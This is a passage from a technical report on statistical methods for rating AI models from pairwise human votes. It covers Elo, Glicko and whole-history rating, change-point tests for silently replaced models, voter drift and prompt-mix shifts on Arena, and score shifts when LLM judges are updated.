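where *s* is the logarithm of a model's strength. For unrelated models they set *k* to 1, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. For two versions of the same model they estimated *k* at 1.37, with a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.76. Votes between such versions are thus as one-sided as the ordinary model would predict for a rating gap 37% larger. For different sizes of one model generation *k* was 1.26, and for other models from the same company 1.12, so the effect grew with how closely the models were related.

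When the predicted win rate is 55%, the actual rate is 57%, and when the prediction is 70%, the actual rate is 76%. Some pairs of models deviate more from their predicted rates. The scores of yi-large-preview and yi-large, two versions of a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, implied that the preview would win 55% of the time, but it won 65% of 229 direct votes that didn't end in a tie.

This effect doesn't seem to be another result of mixing periods. If two versions mostly met their other opponents in different months, a drift in models or voters could distort the comparison between them. Bakshi and colleagues checked for this by giving every model a separate score for each week, so that each pair was compared only through opponents from the same week. The multiplier barely changed, to 1.36. When they dropped each model's first four weeks on the site, it rose to 1.64.

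The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate rests on only 17 pairs of versions, including the March and June versions of GPT-4. It also depends on how ties are counted, and ties are more common between versions of the same model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). The multiplier is 1.37 when ties are left out, but 1.19 under Arena's own rule, which counts a tie as half a win for each model. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.23, with an interval from 0.97 to 2.37, which on its own is compatible with no effect.

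Correcting for related models hardly changes the rankings. On the main set of votes, the correction moved no model by more than 8 points, and no two related models swapped places, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The correction matters to someone who uses the gap between two versions to predict which one people would choose. For the 27-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4, the predicted share choosing the higher-rated version would rise from 54% to about 55%. For the drop from 1200 to 1150 in the worked example, it would rise from 57% to about 60%. People who knew the old version well might therefore notice a replacement somewhat more clearly than the change in rating suggests.

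Having people compare the two versions directly is more reliable. In simulations based on their fitted model, Bakshi and colleagues found that 1,000 direct votes estimated the win rate between an old and a new version with a typical error of 1.5 percentage points. With 1,000 votes spread over other opponents, the error was 3.0 points, and it never fell below about 2.5 however many votes they added, because the formula was wrong for that pair. LMSYS could collect direct votes on GPT-4 because OpenAI still served the March version under its own name. After a silent replacement, the old version is usually unavailable, so nobody outside the company can compare the two directly.

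## Ratings that allow a model's strength to vary

When nobody can compare an old version directly with its replacement, a leaderboard has to rate the replacement from its results against other models and give recent results more weight than old ones. Chess organisations have long given recent results more weight because players improve and decline. Arpad Elo developed the best-known method in 1959, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970 (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, *TrueSkill Through Time*, 2008). Later methods store more about each competitor and make explicit assumptions about how fast strength changes. With all of these methods, a rating that depends on fewer votes responds sooner to a real change but also moves more by chance.

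### Elo's compromise between delay and noise

The Elo system stores one number for each model, its current rating. After a vote, the rating changes to

R_new = R + K · (S − E).

S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a tie. E is the win probability calculated from the two current ratings with the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. K sets the size of the update. With K = 32, a model that beats an equal opponent gains 16 points and the opponent loses 16. After the update, the system can discard the vote.

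*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that the Elo rule fits the Bradley–Terry model one step at a time. After each vote, it shifts the two ratings slightly to make the observed result more probable. A full Bradley–Terry fit goes over all the votes until the ratings stop moving. Elo takes one step per vote and never makes its steps smaller, so its ratings never settle. Arena has described an online score that works this way, and calls its failure to converge both its benefit and its drawback.

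Elo's update rule doesn't model how strength changes over time. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) describes Elo's treatment of time as essentially a by-product of the way it learns from results. K alone determines both how fast a rating follows a real change and how much it moves by chance.

A simple case shows how the two are related. Suppose a model meets only opponents whose ratings are fixed, correct and equal to its own true strength, so that it wins half of its votes. Let *e* be the error in its rating. When *e* is small, the win probability that the ratings imply is about

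E ≈ 1/2 + c · e/4, where c = ln(10)/400 ≈ 0.00576.

The model's actual average score is 1/2, so a vote changes the error by −K · c · e/4 on average. Each vote thus removes a fraction K · c/4 of the error, and the error halves in about

ln(2) / (K · c/4) votes.

Chance also adds new error. Each vote is a win or a loss, 1/2 above or below the average score, so it moves the rating up or down by about K/2 and adds K²/4 to V, the variance of the error. The correction shrinks V by about V · K · c/2 per vote. The two effects balance when V = K/(2c), so the rating fluctuates around the true strength with a standard deviation of √(K/(2c)).

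| K | Votes needed to halve an error | Standard deviation of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,600 | 5 points |
| 1 | 480 | 9 points |
| 4 | 120 | 19 points |
| 32 | 15 | 53 points |

If we multiply the halving time by the variance, K cancels out and leaves 2 · ln(2)/c², or about 41,800. Halving the random fluctuation therefore always makes the response four times slower.

In the earlier example, a model silently fell from 1200 to 1150 while its opponents stayed at 1000. Its Bradley–Terry rating took 30,000 new votes to fall to 1160. An Elo rating with K = 4 would reach 1160 in about 350 votes on average. But the Elo rating would have a standard deviation of 19 points, so it would often be at 1130 or 1170 afterwards even if the model didn't change again.

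The best value of K depends on how fast a competitor's true strength changes. If it takes a random step of typical size *w* between votes, the delay adds 2w²/(K · c) to the variance of the error, and the total variance is smallest when K = 2w. So K = 4 suits a competitor whose strength typically moves 2 points per vote, or about 20 points over 100 votes, since random steps partly cancel out. Chess uses larger values. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that K is usually 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. A novice can improve a lot in a few dozen games, but a language model may collect thousands of votes between updates, so it needs a much smaller K.

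On a real leaderboard, the opponents' ratings fluctuate too. In Szczecinski's more general analysis, convergence time is again inversely proportional to K, and variance is proportional to it. After six years of FIFA's ranking of men's football teams, which uses an Elo rule, the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had still not converged. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves that the ratings settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation, which narrows to the true strengths as K approaches zero. In simulations, even the long-run average of a rating is slightly off for any K above zero, and no formula is known for correcting it.

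### Ratings that carry their own uncertainty

Elo uses the same K for a model with 50 votes and for one with 50,000. Mark Glickman's Glicko system, from 1995, stores a second number for each competitor, the rating deviation σ, which is the standard error of the rating. It processes results in batches called rating periods. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, give the update as

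R_new = R + c · σ_new² · Σ g_j · (S_j − E_j), with 1/σ_new² = 1/σ² + 1/d².

The sum runs over the results in the period. The term 1/d² is the amount of information in those results, and g_j reduces the weight of a result when the opponent's rating is uncertain. The product c · σ_new² replaces K. It is about 58 at a deviation of 100 points and about 2 at 20 points, so a newcomer's rating moves much faster than an established one.

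Glicko widens a rating's deviation as time passes, because if the deviation could only shrink, an established rating would eventually stop responding to change. According to Coulom's *Whole-History Rating*, systems of this type assume that uncertainty grows with the square root of time, as it does in a random walk, a path made of many small independent steps up or down. The system's operator chooses the rate of growth, which is the same for every competitor. Because old votes lose their value, the deviation has a lower limit, and no number of votes can make a model's rating perfectly precise.

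Glicko-2 adds a third number, volatility, which estimates how erratically a competitor's strength changes. If the results of a period differ from the predictions by more than chance and the existing deviation can explain, the volatility rises. This widens the deviation and makes the next updates larger. Once results become consistent again, the deviation narrows. *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) says the system allows for "sudden surges in underlying skill". The statistical model behind it comes from *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* (Glickman, 2001).

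Glicko-2 seems the best suited to a silently replaced language model among the methods that keep only a few numbers per competitor. Whether it would react to the replacement depends on the number of votes in each rating period. With 100 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a model's measured strength is 35 points, so a 50-point drop is hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, and the same drop is easy to detect.

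### Fitting the whole history

Elo and both versions of Glicko process results in order and don't correct earlier ratings. In Coulom's example, two new players, A and B, play many games against each other and none against anyone else. A then plays established opponents and its rating rises. B's rating should rise too, since the earlier games showed how B compares with A, but it doesn't change.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft built for its Xbox Live games service, has the same limitation. It stores a mean and a variance for each player and assumes that skill drifts by a normally distributed amount between periods. TrueSkill Through Time (Dangauthier and colleagues) gives each player a separate skill for every year and links neighbouring years by the same drift. The calculation passes information forwards and backwards between years until the estimates stop changing, so a win can count for more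 once the loser turns out to have been strong. The method must store every result and every year's estimate. The calculation took less than ten minutes on a single Pentium 4 processor for 3.5 million chess games played between 1850 and 2006.

The model fit the chess results best when it allowed a typical drift in skill of 60 points a year on its own scale, rather than constant skill or a separate skill for every year. When a player has no recent games, the estimate becomes less certain. The uncertainty in Bobby Fischer's estimate grew very large during his 20 years of inactivity after 1972, then shrank towards his 1992 rematch with Boris Spassky.

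Coulom's Whole-History Rating works with days instead of years. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula for each game and lets each strength follow a random walk. It then looks for the complete set of rating histories that maximises

Σ log P(winner beats loser) − Σ (change in rating)² / (2 · w² · days elapsed).

The sum on the left covers all the games and rewards ratings that explain the results. The sum on the right covers each player's successive playing days and penalises ratings that change quickly between them. The constant *w* is the typical drift per day. Setting it to zero gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and setting it very high rates each day almost separately. Coulom also adds a virtual win and a virtual loss for each player, which keeps every rating finite. Fitting 10.8 million games from a server for the board game Go took about seven minutes, and adding one more game took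 less than a millisecond.

To compare methods, Coulom tuned each of them on Go games played up to May 2005 and then predicted the winners of 2.3 million later ones:

| Method | Treatment of past games | Winners predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | keeps one number per player | 55.12% |
| Glicko | keeps a rating and its uncertainty | 55.52% |
| TrueSkill | keeps a mean and a variance | 55.54% |
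| Static Bradley–Terry | weights all games equally | 55.67% |
| Decayed history | gives older games less weight | 55.70% |
| Whole-History Rating | fits a random walk for each player | 55.79% |

A difference of about 0.09 percentage points is statistically significant here, so the static model, which assumes that players never improve, predicted better than all three methods that keep only a summary of each player. Coulom found this surprising because many of the players were beginners who improved greatly during the test period. Keeping all the games seems to have helped more than allowing for change, though Whole-History Rating did best by doing both. Arena already keeps its votes, so it could fit random walks without going back to Elo.

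Allowing for change makes ratings less precise. The best value of w² for Go was 14, which means a typical drift of 3.7 points a day. Suppose a language model drifted at that rate and collected 100 votes a day against evenly matched opponents of known strength. The standard error of its latest rating would level off at about 11 points. For a day in the middle of the record, it would be about 8 points, because the estimate would use votes from both before and after that day. If the model's strength were constant, a static fit to 100 days of votes would have a standard error of 3.5 points.

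### Comparisons on language models

Several groups have compared rating methods on votes about language models, but none tested models that change. Boubdir and colleagues assume that language models have "static capabilities". They simulated 1,000 votes between two models and shuffled the order. When the models were nearly equal, a different order could reverse their Elo ranking, especially with a large K. Averaging over at least 100 orders made the ratings stable, but like LMSYS's shuffling, it discards the original order, which would reveal a change.

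Daynauth and colleagues compared Elo, Glicko, Bradley–Terry and a method based on random walks between competitors, using 244,978 Arena votes on 57 models. Bradley–Terry best preserved transitivity. When most voters preferred A to B and B to C, it ranked the three in that order 77% of the time, against 68% for Elo and 57% for Glicko. But Elo best predicted how many votes each model would win in a held-out quarter of the data, scoring 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.88 for Glicko and 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. On a smaller dataset in which all models had similar numbers of votes, the methods all scored between 0.87 and 0.88. Daynauth and colleagues still advise against Elo because its results depend so much on K, and recommend Glicko for large datasets with uneven numbers of votes.

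Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested rating systems under conditions closer to those of a live leaderboard. They went through three sets of Arena votes in chronological order and predicted each result, including ties, before updating the ratings. On 24,000 votes about search tools, Elo predicted 43.9% of results correctly, while Glicko-2, TrueSkill and an online form of Bradley–Terry predicted between 46.3% and 47.0% correctly. On 30,000 votes about models that interpret images, Elo reached 42.8% and the others about 47%.

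The online Bradley–Terry rule that Tang and colleagues give is the Elo rule in different units, and neither version stores any uncertainty. Elo's worse result must therefore come from the choice of step size or the handling of ties, and it is little evidence of which method would follow a changing model better. Ties made up 30–40% of the votes, and skipping the update after a tie improved Elo's accuracy by about 3% in relative terms, more than it improved any other method's.

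Researchers could test these methods properly on Arena's past votes, because the date its combined GPT-4 entry switched versions is known. They could leave the two versions under one name, run each method on the votes, and count how many votes it needed to detect the change.

A leaderboard can also show two ratings side by side. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena for AI agents that operate a computer. The arena updates an Elo-style rating after every vote and regularly refits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. The refit is the official rating, because it doesn't depend on the order of the votes and can leave out a vote that later proves invalid. The arena also shows the running Elo-style rating so that voters can see the effect of their votes. A lasting gap between the two ratings could also be a sign that a model has changed, but the paper doesn't test this use and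 contains no measurements from a working system.

### Sudden replacements and change-point tests

A random walk describes a chess player reasonably well, because players learn and age gradually. A language model's strength usually stays constant until the provider replaces the model, then shifts, perhaps within an hour, to a new constant level. With Coulom's value for *w*, a 50-point fall in one day incurs a penalty of 50²/(2 · 14), or 89 units of log-likelihood. The same fall spread evenly over 30 days incurs a penalty of only 3 units, so the fit will show a gradual decline unless the votes very strongly contradict it.

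With 100 votes a day against evenly matched opponents, the fitted rating would have fallen about halfway by the day of the replacement. It would be about 9 points too low nine days before the replacement and about 9 points too high nine days after. Someone looking at the curve would conclude that the model had been getting worse for weeks, starting before the provider replaced it. A larger *w* would make the fall steeper but would also make the rating noisier during the long periods without changes.

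Such a model is better described as having constant strength between occasional jumps. Ratings Central's *Table Tennis Ratings Via Poisson Jumps* treats a player's strength this way, with jumps at random times. The alternative is to test for a jump directly, using a change-point test, and split the record at the date of the jump.

If the date is known, the test only has to compare the win rates before and after it. For a model that wins a share p₁ of its votes before the change and p₂ after it, the number of votes required on each side is about

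n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the given size. If a model starts out evenly matched with its opponents and loses 20 rating points, its win rate falls from 50% to 47.1%. Detecting this takes about 4,750 votes on each side, not counting ties:

| Drop in rating | New win rate | Votes needed on each side |
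|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 48.6% | 19,000 |
| 20 points | 47.1% | 4,750 |
| 50 points | 42.9% | 760 |
| 100 points | 36.0% | 190 |

A popular model can collect 4,750 votes if it stays in service for a few months, but a version that the provider withdraws after four days would need nearly 1,200 votes a day to reach that total.

When a model changes silently, the date of the change is usually unknown too. In *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022) estimate such dates by dividing the record into periods. Their method fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each period and adds a fixed penalty for every period, so an extra split has to improve the fit by more than the penalty. An efficient search finds the best division without trying every combination. Li and colleagues prove that, given enough votes, the method very probably finds the right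 number of changes and places them close to the true dates.

The number of votes required can be large. Li and colleagues allow every competitor's strength to change at once, and in the simplest case the number of votes required grows roughly with the square of the number of competitors. Someone who suspects one particular model can need fewer votes by testing only that model's results, but each additional date tested raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose an analyst tests 52 weekly dates and keeps the overall risk at 5% by allowing each date 1/52 of that risk. Detecting the 20-point drop then takes about 10,400 votes on each side instead of 4,750.

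### A shared rating for versions of one model

Once a leaderboard has split a model's record, the new version has few votes and an imprecise rating. Rating it from scratch seems wasteful, since an updated model usually resembles the version it replaced. Arena's extension of the Bradley–Terry model could help. It treats a competitor's strength as the sum of several parts and estimates them together. Arena has used it to score the model, tools and framework of AI agents separately.

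For an updated model, the parts could be one for the name and one for the version:

strength of a version = shared part + version part.

The votes alone can't separate the shared part of a rating from the version parts, because adding 10 points to the shared part and subtracting 10 from every version part leaves each total unchanged. Arena's method also includes a penalty on large values, which here would keep the version parts small. A new version with no votes would then start at the shared rating and move away from it as its own votes came in.

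Suppose the organiser expects successive versions to differ by about 30 points, sets the penalty to match, and already knows the old version's strength precisely. After about 134 votes against evenly matched opponents, the new version's votes would influence its rating as much as the old rating does. After 1,000 votes, they would have 88% of the influence. The old rating therefore steadies the early results but soon has little influence. If the provider made an unusually large change, though, the new version's rating would start out badly wrong, and its interval would probably be too narrow to reflect the error.

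Like the change-point test with a known date, this method works only if the organiser knows which votes belong to which version. It can't find a silent change, but the organiser could use it after a change-point test has found one.

### Frozen models and the zero of the scale

Even a method that finds the right date for a change can't determine from the votes which model changed. Win probabilities depend only on differences between ratings, so adding the same amount to every rating changes none of them. In a static fit, this only means that someone has to choose where the scale starts. When ratings vary over time, a different amount can be added each day without changing that day's win probabilities. Suppose A used to beat B in 57% of votes and now wins only half. The expected votes are the same whether A fell by 50 points, B rose by 50, or A fell by 25 and B rose by 25.

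Rating methods set the overall level of the ratings by convention. Li and colleagues require the strengths to add up to zero. In Elo with equal K for all models, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the total stays constant. The random-walk penalty favours the history with the least overall movement. If one of ten models becomes 50 points weaker and the other nine stay the same, all three conventions lower the changed model's rating by 45 points and raise the other nine by 5. If five of the ten had improved by 50 points instead, their ratings would rise by only 25, and those of the five unchanged models would fall by 25. Users of an unchanged model could then wrongly cite its falling rating as proof that the provider had made it worse.

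Chess historians face the same problem when they compare champions from different eras. Rod Edwards, who developed a system of historical chess ratings, argued that if two equal players learned of a breakthrough in chess theory at the same time and played only each other, their results would show no improvement. Dangauthier and colleagues cite this argument and reply that knowledge spreads unevenly among many players, so the improvement may show up when players who have learned something beat those who haven't. This helps only if some competitors lag behind the others, and even then we have to assume that those competitors did not get worse.

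AI models allow a better solution because a model, unlike a chess player, can stay exactly as it was. An organiser can keep a frozen reference model in the comparisons and hold its rating at, say, 1000. A model whose rating falls by 50 points has then become weaker relative to one that hasn't changed. The organiser should have the reference model's weights and always run them with the same software, numerical precision, system prompt and settings. A dated snapshot on a provider's servers is a less reliable reference, since outsiders have to trust that the provider hasn't changed how it serves the model.

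References also become less useful as other models improve. A reference that trails another model by 400 points wins one vote in eleven, and each vote between them provides about a third as much information as a vote between equals. The organiser therefore has to add newer references before the old ones fall too far behind, and compare new and old references directly. With 5,000 votes between evenly matched references, each of these links has a standard error of about 5 points. After four links, the standard error relative to the original zero is about 10 points.

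At least two frozen reference models are worth keeping in use at any time. The win rate between them should vary only by chance, so any larger change must come from the voters or the questions they ask.

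## Changes in the judges, the prompts and the opponents

Arena has run something like this check by accident, because many fixed models stayed on the site for months and were repeatedly compared with each other. Chen and colleagues used 1,260,967 blind votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of fixed models, to test whether people's verdicts on the same models changed. Voters became steadily harsher, so a provider that tracked how often they rejected one unchanged model's answers would probably have concluded that the model was getting worse.

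### Harsher verdicts on the same models

A voter who prefers answer A to answer B makes a relative judgment. A voter who clicks "both are bad" makes an absolute one, because neither answer meets the standard the voter has in mind. Chen and colleagues write the second case as

"both are bad" if max(q_A, q_B) < r,

where *q_A* and *q_B* are the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and *r* is the lowest quality the voter accepts. For a given pair of models, these votes can become more common because *r* rises or because voters look more closely and notice more flaws. Either way, the voter has changed. But the answers may also have got worse, for example because people ask harder questions or because someone changed how the models run.

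The selection of models on Arena changed all the time, so a plain monthly average would not separate harsher voters from different models. Chen and colleagues instead fitted

share of "both are bad" = α_pair + β · (months since May 2023).

Each pair of models has its own baseline, α (a pair fixed effect), which accounts for how good the two models are. The slope β therefore depends only on how verdicts on the same two models changed over time. The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, and the share averaged 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

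As "both are bad" votes became more common, votes for one of the two answers became less common, while ordinary ties stayed about as common as before. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January. The trend was 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval that allows a total change of about 2 points in either direction. Over the same months, "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023, at one point falling 9 points below its starting level. That fall may not mean much, because only 8% of the votes come from 2023 and they cover a small set of early models. Still, the evidence that rankings held steady covers less than eight months.

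Ratings can also change when preferences don't. In their own Bradley–Terry ratings, Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as a tie, or half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger of two models consistently wins 66.5% of the votes that have a winner. If those votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, its average score falls from 61.6% to 59.2%, and its lead shrinks from 82 rating points to 65, so the weaker model seems to be catching up.

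To test whether the harsher verdicts came from new visitors or from people changing their minds, Chen and colleagues tracked voters by an identifier derived from their network address. Among the 24,508 identifiers seen over at least a month, rejections by the same identifier rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though this comparison used only 11,642 votes. A household or an office can share a network address, so one identifier may represent several people.

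Later newcomers were harsher too. Their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. Experience on Arena can't explain this, since they had none on record.

Chen and colleagues argue that people get used to better AI wherever they meet it and come to expect more. The average rating of the models on Arena rose by 245 points over the period, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Their explanation is plausible, but the average rating rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data about as well. Any adaptation must be slow, because meeting a strong model in one comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next.

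A sudden jump at the end of the record fits this explanation less well. Around 7 August 2024, the share of rejections on fixed pairs rose by 8.7 points, while daily traffic grew from about 5,800 votes to 7,500. Regular visitors are unlikely to have raised their standards overnight, so different people may have started voting. Leaving out that last week lowers the trend only from 1.71 to 1.56 points a month.

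### Whether the fixed models stayed fixed

All of this assumes that the models didn't change, but whoever runs a fixed version can still alter its serving stack.

The log contains only the lengths of prompts and answers and some labels, not the text itself, so Chen and colleagues used length as a warning sign. They estimated the monthly change in answer length for 40 fixed models that were active for at least three months, adjusting for the opponent, prompt length and whether the prompt was in English. They counted a model as stable if its answer length changed by less than 0.5% a month, or by less than 1% if the trend was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only eight models met this standard. Answers from Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, grew by 5.9% a month, while those from Claude 3 Opus shrank by 3.2%.

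They then repeated the main analysis on narrower groups of pairs:

| Both models in the pair are | Rise in "both are bad", points a month | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| fixed versions of any kind | 1.71 | 1,260,967 |
| open-weight models | 2.12 | 268,423 |
| dated snapshots from OpenAI or Anthropic | 1.41 | 220,514 |
| models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 42,103 |
| dated snapshots with stable answer length | 0.97 | 29,369 |

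The rise appears in every group, so it is hard to attribute to a few providers changing their models. But it is smallest in the group with the strictest check, so changes in how the models ran may have caused part of it. The groups also differ, however, in which models they contain and when people judged them.

Average answer length is a crude test of whether a model has changed. It can rise when the model is the same, because harder questions tend to need longer answers. It can also stay the same if a provider rounds the weights or sends some requests to a cheaper model. The steady preference for the stronger model in 2024 is evidence that few pairs had a large change to only one model, but all the models could still have become worse by a similar amount, for example because of a new setting on Arena's own servers.

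Chen and colleagues also tested whether the prompts or the website could explain the trend. Adjusting for the prompts' language, difficulty, subject and length lowered the trend only to 1.57 points a month. It was 1.30 on easy English prompts with no follow-up. The voting page changed 56 times during the study, but the trend was still at least 1.03 within the periods between changes.

Harsher judges are still the best explanation for most of the rise. The votes end in August 2024, and voters have since seen much stronger models, so we don't know how far the rise continued.

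### Subtracting the shared drift

Eighteen fixed models had at least 10,000 votes spread over at least four months. Seventeen of them showed a statistically significant rise in the share of "both are bad" votes on their own pairs, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. Someone monitoring each model separately would have flagged seventeen models that had not changed.

Chen and colleagues removed most of this rise by using the other fixed models as a reference. For each of the eighteen, they estimated each month's effect on the verdicts, using only pairs that didn't include that model. They then subtracted these effects from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. If rejections rose by 6 points on one model's pairs between March and June and by 5 points on everyone else's, only 1 point would remain. After this correction, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three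 models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a downward trend.

The correction doesn't depend on why verdicts became harsher. It removes the effects of stricter voters and of any website change that hurt all models equally. Anyone checking whether a particular model changed needs both effects removed. The four models with remaining trends may have changed, or the newer questions may have suited them unusually well or badly.

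A provider may still want the uncorrected figure. If people now need more from an AI model, an old model satisfies them less often, even though it works as well as before. Chen and colleagues recommend that platforms publish both figures.

### Shifting prompts and retired models

Subtracting a common trend works only if the change affects all models alike, and a change in the prompts often doesn't. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that non-English prompts grew from 23.9% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The share in Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. The shares of mathematics, coding and longer conversations also increased.

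Changes of this size can move a rating noticeably. A model might win 60% of its votes on English prompts and 45% on the rest, always against opponents of the same overall strength. With the language mix of April 2023, it would win 56.4% of all votes and lead those opponents by 45 rating points. With the mix of January 2025, it would win 53.5% and lead by 24, a loss of 21 points even though it had not become worse at anything.

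Leaderboards retire old models, so old and new models face different mixes of judges, prompts and opponents. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models on Arena had almost stopped appearing without any notice, while Arena's published code listed only 47 as retired. They argue that this breaks an assumption of the Bradley–Terry model. It can estimate how A compares with C from their results against B, but only if the comparisons measure the same thing. If A beats B at chess and B beats C at tennis, those results don't show whether A would beat C at tennis.

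Their first simulation has four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. The models' strengths depend heavily on the task. B, for example, beats D in 90% of comparisons on the first task but only 20% on the second. Most of the first 1,000 comparisons use the first task, and most of the next 1,000 use the second. In one version, all four models take part throughout. In the other, D retires halfway, so its record comes mostly from the task on which it does badly against B. The two versions produce completely different rankings. Retiring D lowers A and D in the ranking and raises B and C, so it also misplaces models that stayed in the comparisons.

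This example proves that the problem can occur, but it is extreme. Few real models are likely to go from losing nine times in ten to winning four times in five when the topic changes. Singh and colleagues also treat the ranking from the full history as the true one, but that ranking is an average over two task mixes. A user who cares only about the second task would want neither ranking.

The second simulation tests how the ranking changes when some models never meet. Seven models with true ratings between 1000 and 1450 take part in 2,000 comparisons. The fitted ranking is correct when every model can meet every other, but four of the seven are misplaced when each meets only a few of the others. In the worst case, where no comparisons link two groups of models, the votes can't be used to compare the groups.

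Singh and colleagues warn that retiring many models could split Arena's network like this, but they don't show that it has. A split seems unlikely as long as Arena keeps the old votes and replaces its models gradually, since each new model is compared with some models that were compared with the previous generation. Long chains of indirect comparisons are a more realistic concern, because they accumulate random error and the effects of any changes in the prompts.

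Arena's reply to the paper doesn't address either simulation. Arena promised only to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the ones it had retired. It responded mostly to other criticisms, especially the claim that companies gain an unfair advantage by testing many private versions and publishing the best. Arena estimated that gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, much less than the paper suggested, and its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, covers only that question. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's contributors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose that Cohere had complained to Arena about how rarely one of its models appeared.

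Arena has since kept part of its promise. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of its policy, says that a public list records every model retired from these comparisons, and that Arena reweights the votes so that scores "remain unbiased" however often it shows each model. Reweighting can correct for showing some pairs more often than others, but a retired model has no votes on this year's questions to reweight.

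Arena itself also changes the mix of votes. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons between two models, and in May it began counting those votes. Arena said that these votes involve longer and harder prompts, with more coding, and that scores might shift slightly as it added the votes from previous months. It introduced two corrections at the time, one for the position of the answers and one for which company's model had been in the chat before, but neither adjusts for the different prompts.

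The new votes also have no ties, since Arena discards a comparison if the visitor skips the vote. The lack of ties can by itself widen the gaps between ratings. In the earlier example, the lead that shrank from 82 points to 65 as ties became more common would be 119 points if every vote had a winner.

Keeping some old models in service would help with both problems, because they would be tested on the new prompts and compared directly with newer models. Singh and colleagues propose retiring the weakest 30% within each group of proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source models, instead of removing open models more often. A stricter solution, which Chen and colleagues mention, is to save a set of prompts with their answers and have people judge the same text again later. Because the text is fixed, any difference in the results must come from the judges. Repeating this regularly is expensive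 with human judges but cheap when the judge is a model.

### Judges that are models themselves

Many evaluations now use a language model as the judge. It reads an answer, or two competing answers, and returns a score or a preference. In October 2026, Arena switched to such a judge for its measure of how reliably AI agents use a computer's command line. Previously, a simple set of rules decided whether a command had failed. Arena changed the scoring formula at the same time and reported that many models had shifted.

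A judge behind an endpoint can change in all the ways that other hosted models can. When it does, the scores of every system it evaluates may move at once. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how large such shifts can be. Twelve models hosted on Amazon's cloud each graded the same 977 Brazilian school essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The twelve included five pairs of older and newer models from the same company:

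| Old judge → new judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The essays were identical, so a school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its pupils' average drop by 133 points with no change in their writing. The two versions agreed almost equally well with human graders on which essays were better (correlations of 0.51 and 0.53), so someone who checked only that correlation would have missed the drop. A careful user could have noticed these replacements because the version names changed. If a provider made one of them without changing the name, the effect on the scores would be the same, though Sunkavalli didn't observe a provider doing this.

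The average isn't the only thing that can change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score for an item as

score = g(w · z + b).

Here *z* is a list of the judge's assessments of the item, such as how sound and how original it is, and *w* is the weight the judge gives each one. The number *b* is the judge's general leniency, and the function *g* converts the result to the scoring scale. If a new version of the judge changes only *b*, all scores move up or down together, and a simple correction restores the old scale. If *w* changes, some items swap places, and no conversion of the old scores can recover the new order. If *g* becomes nearly flat, the judge gives almost everything the same score and is useless for that task.

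Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight judges on proposals for machine-learning research, fixing the exact weights so that the provider's serving stack couldn't confound the results. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of test items, but on the main set the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it wrote a different, specific justification for each one, so someone reading a few of its reviews might not have noticed the problem. Of the proposals in the top 30% under the previous version, 59% fell out of that group. The same judge could still tell good from bad in a test on code reviews, so a judge that passes a check on one task may fail on another.

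Newer judges aren't always stricter, although people who build evaluation systems often assume they are. These results show this, as do Sunkavalli's, where two of the five updates raised the scores. Newer judges aren't reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive releases of the hosted model MiniMax and found no reliable improvement from one to the next.

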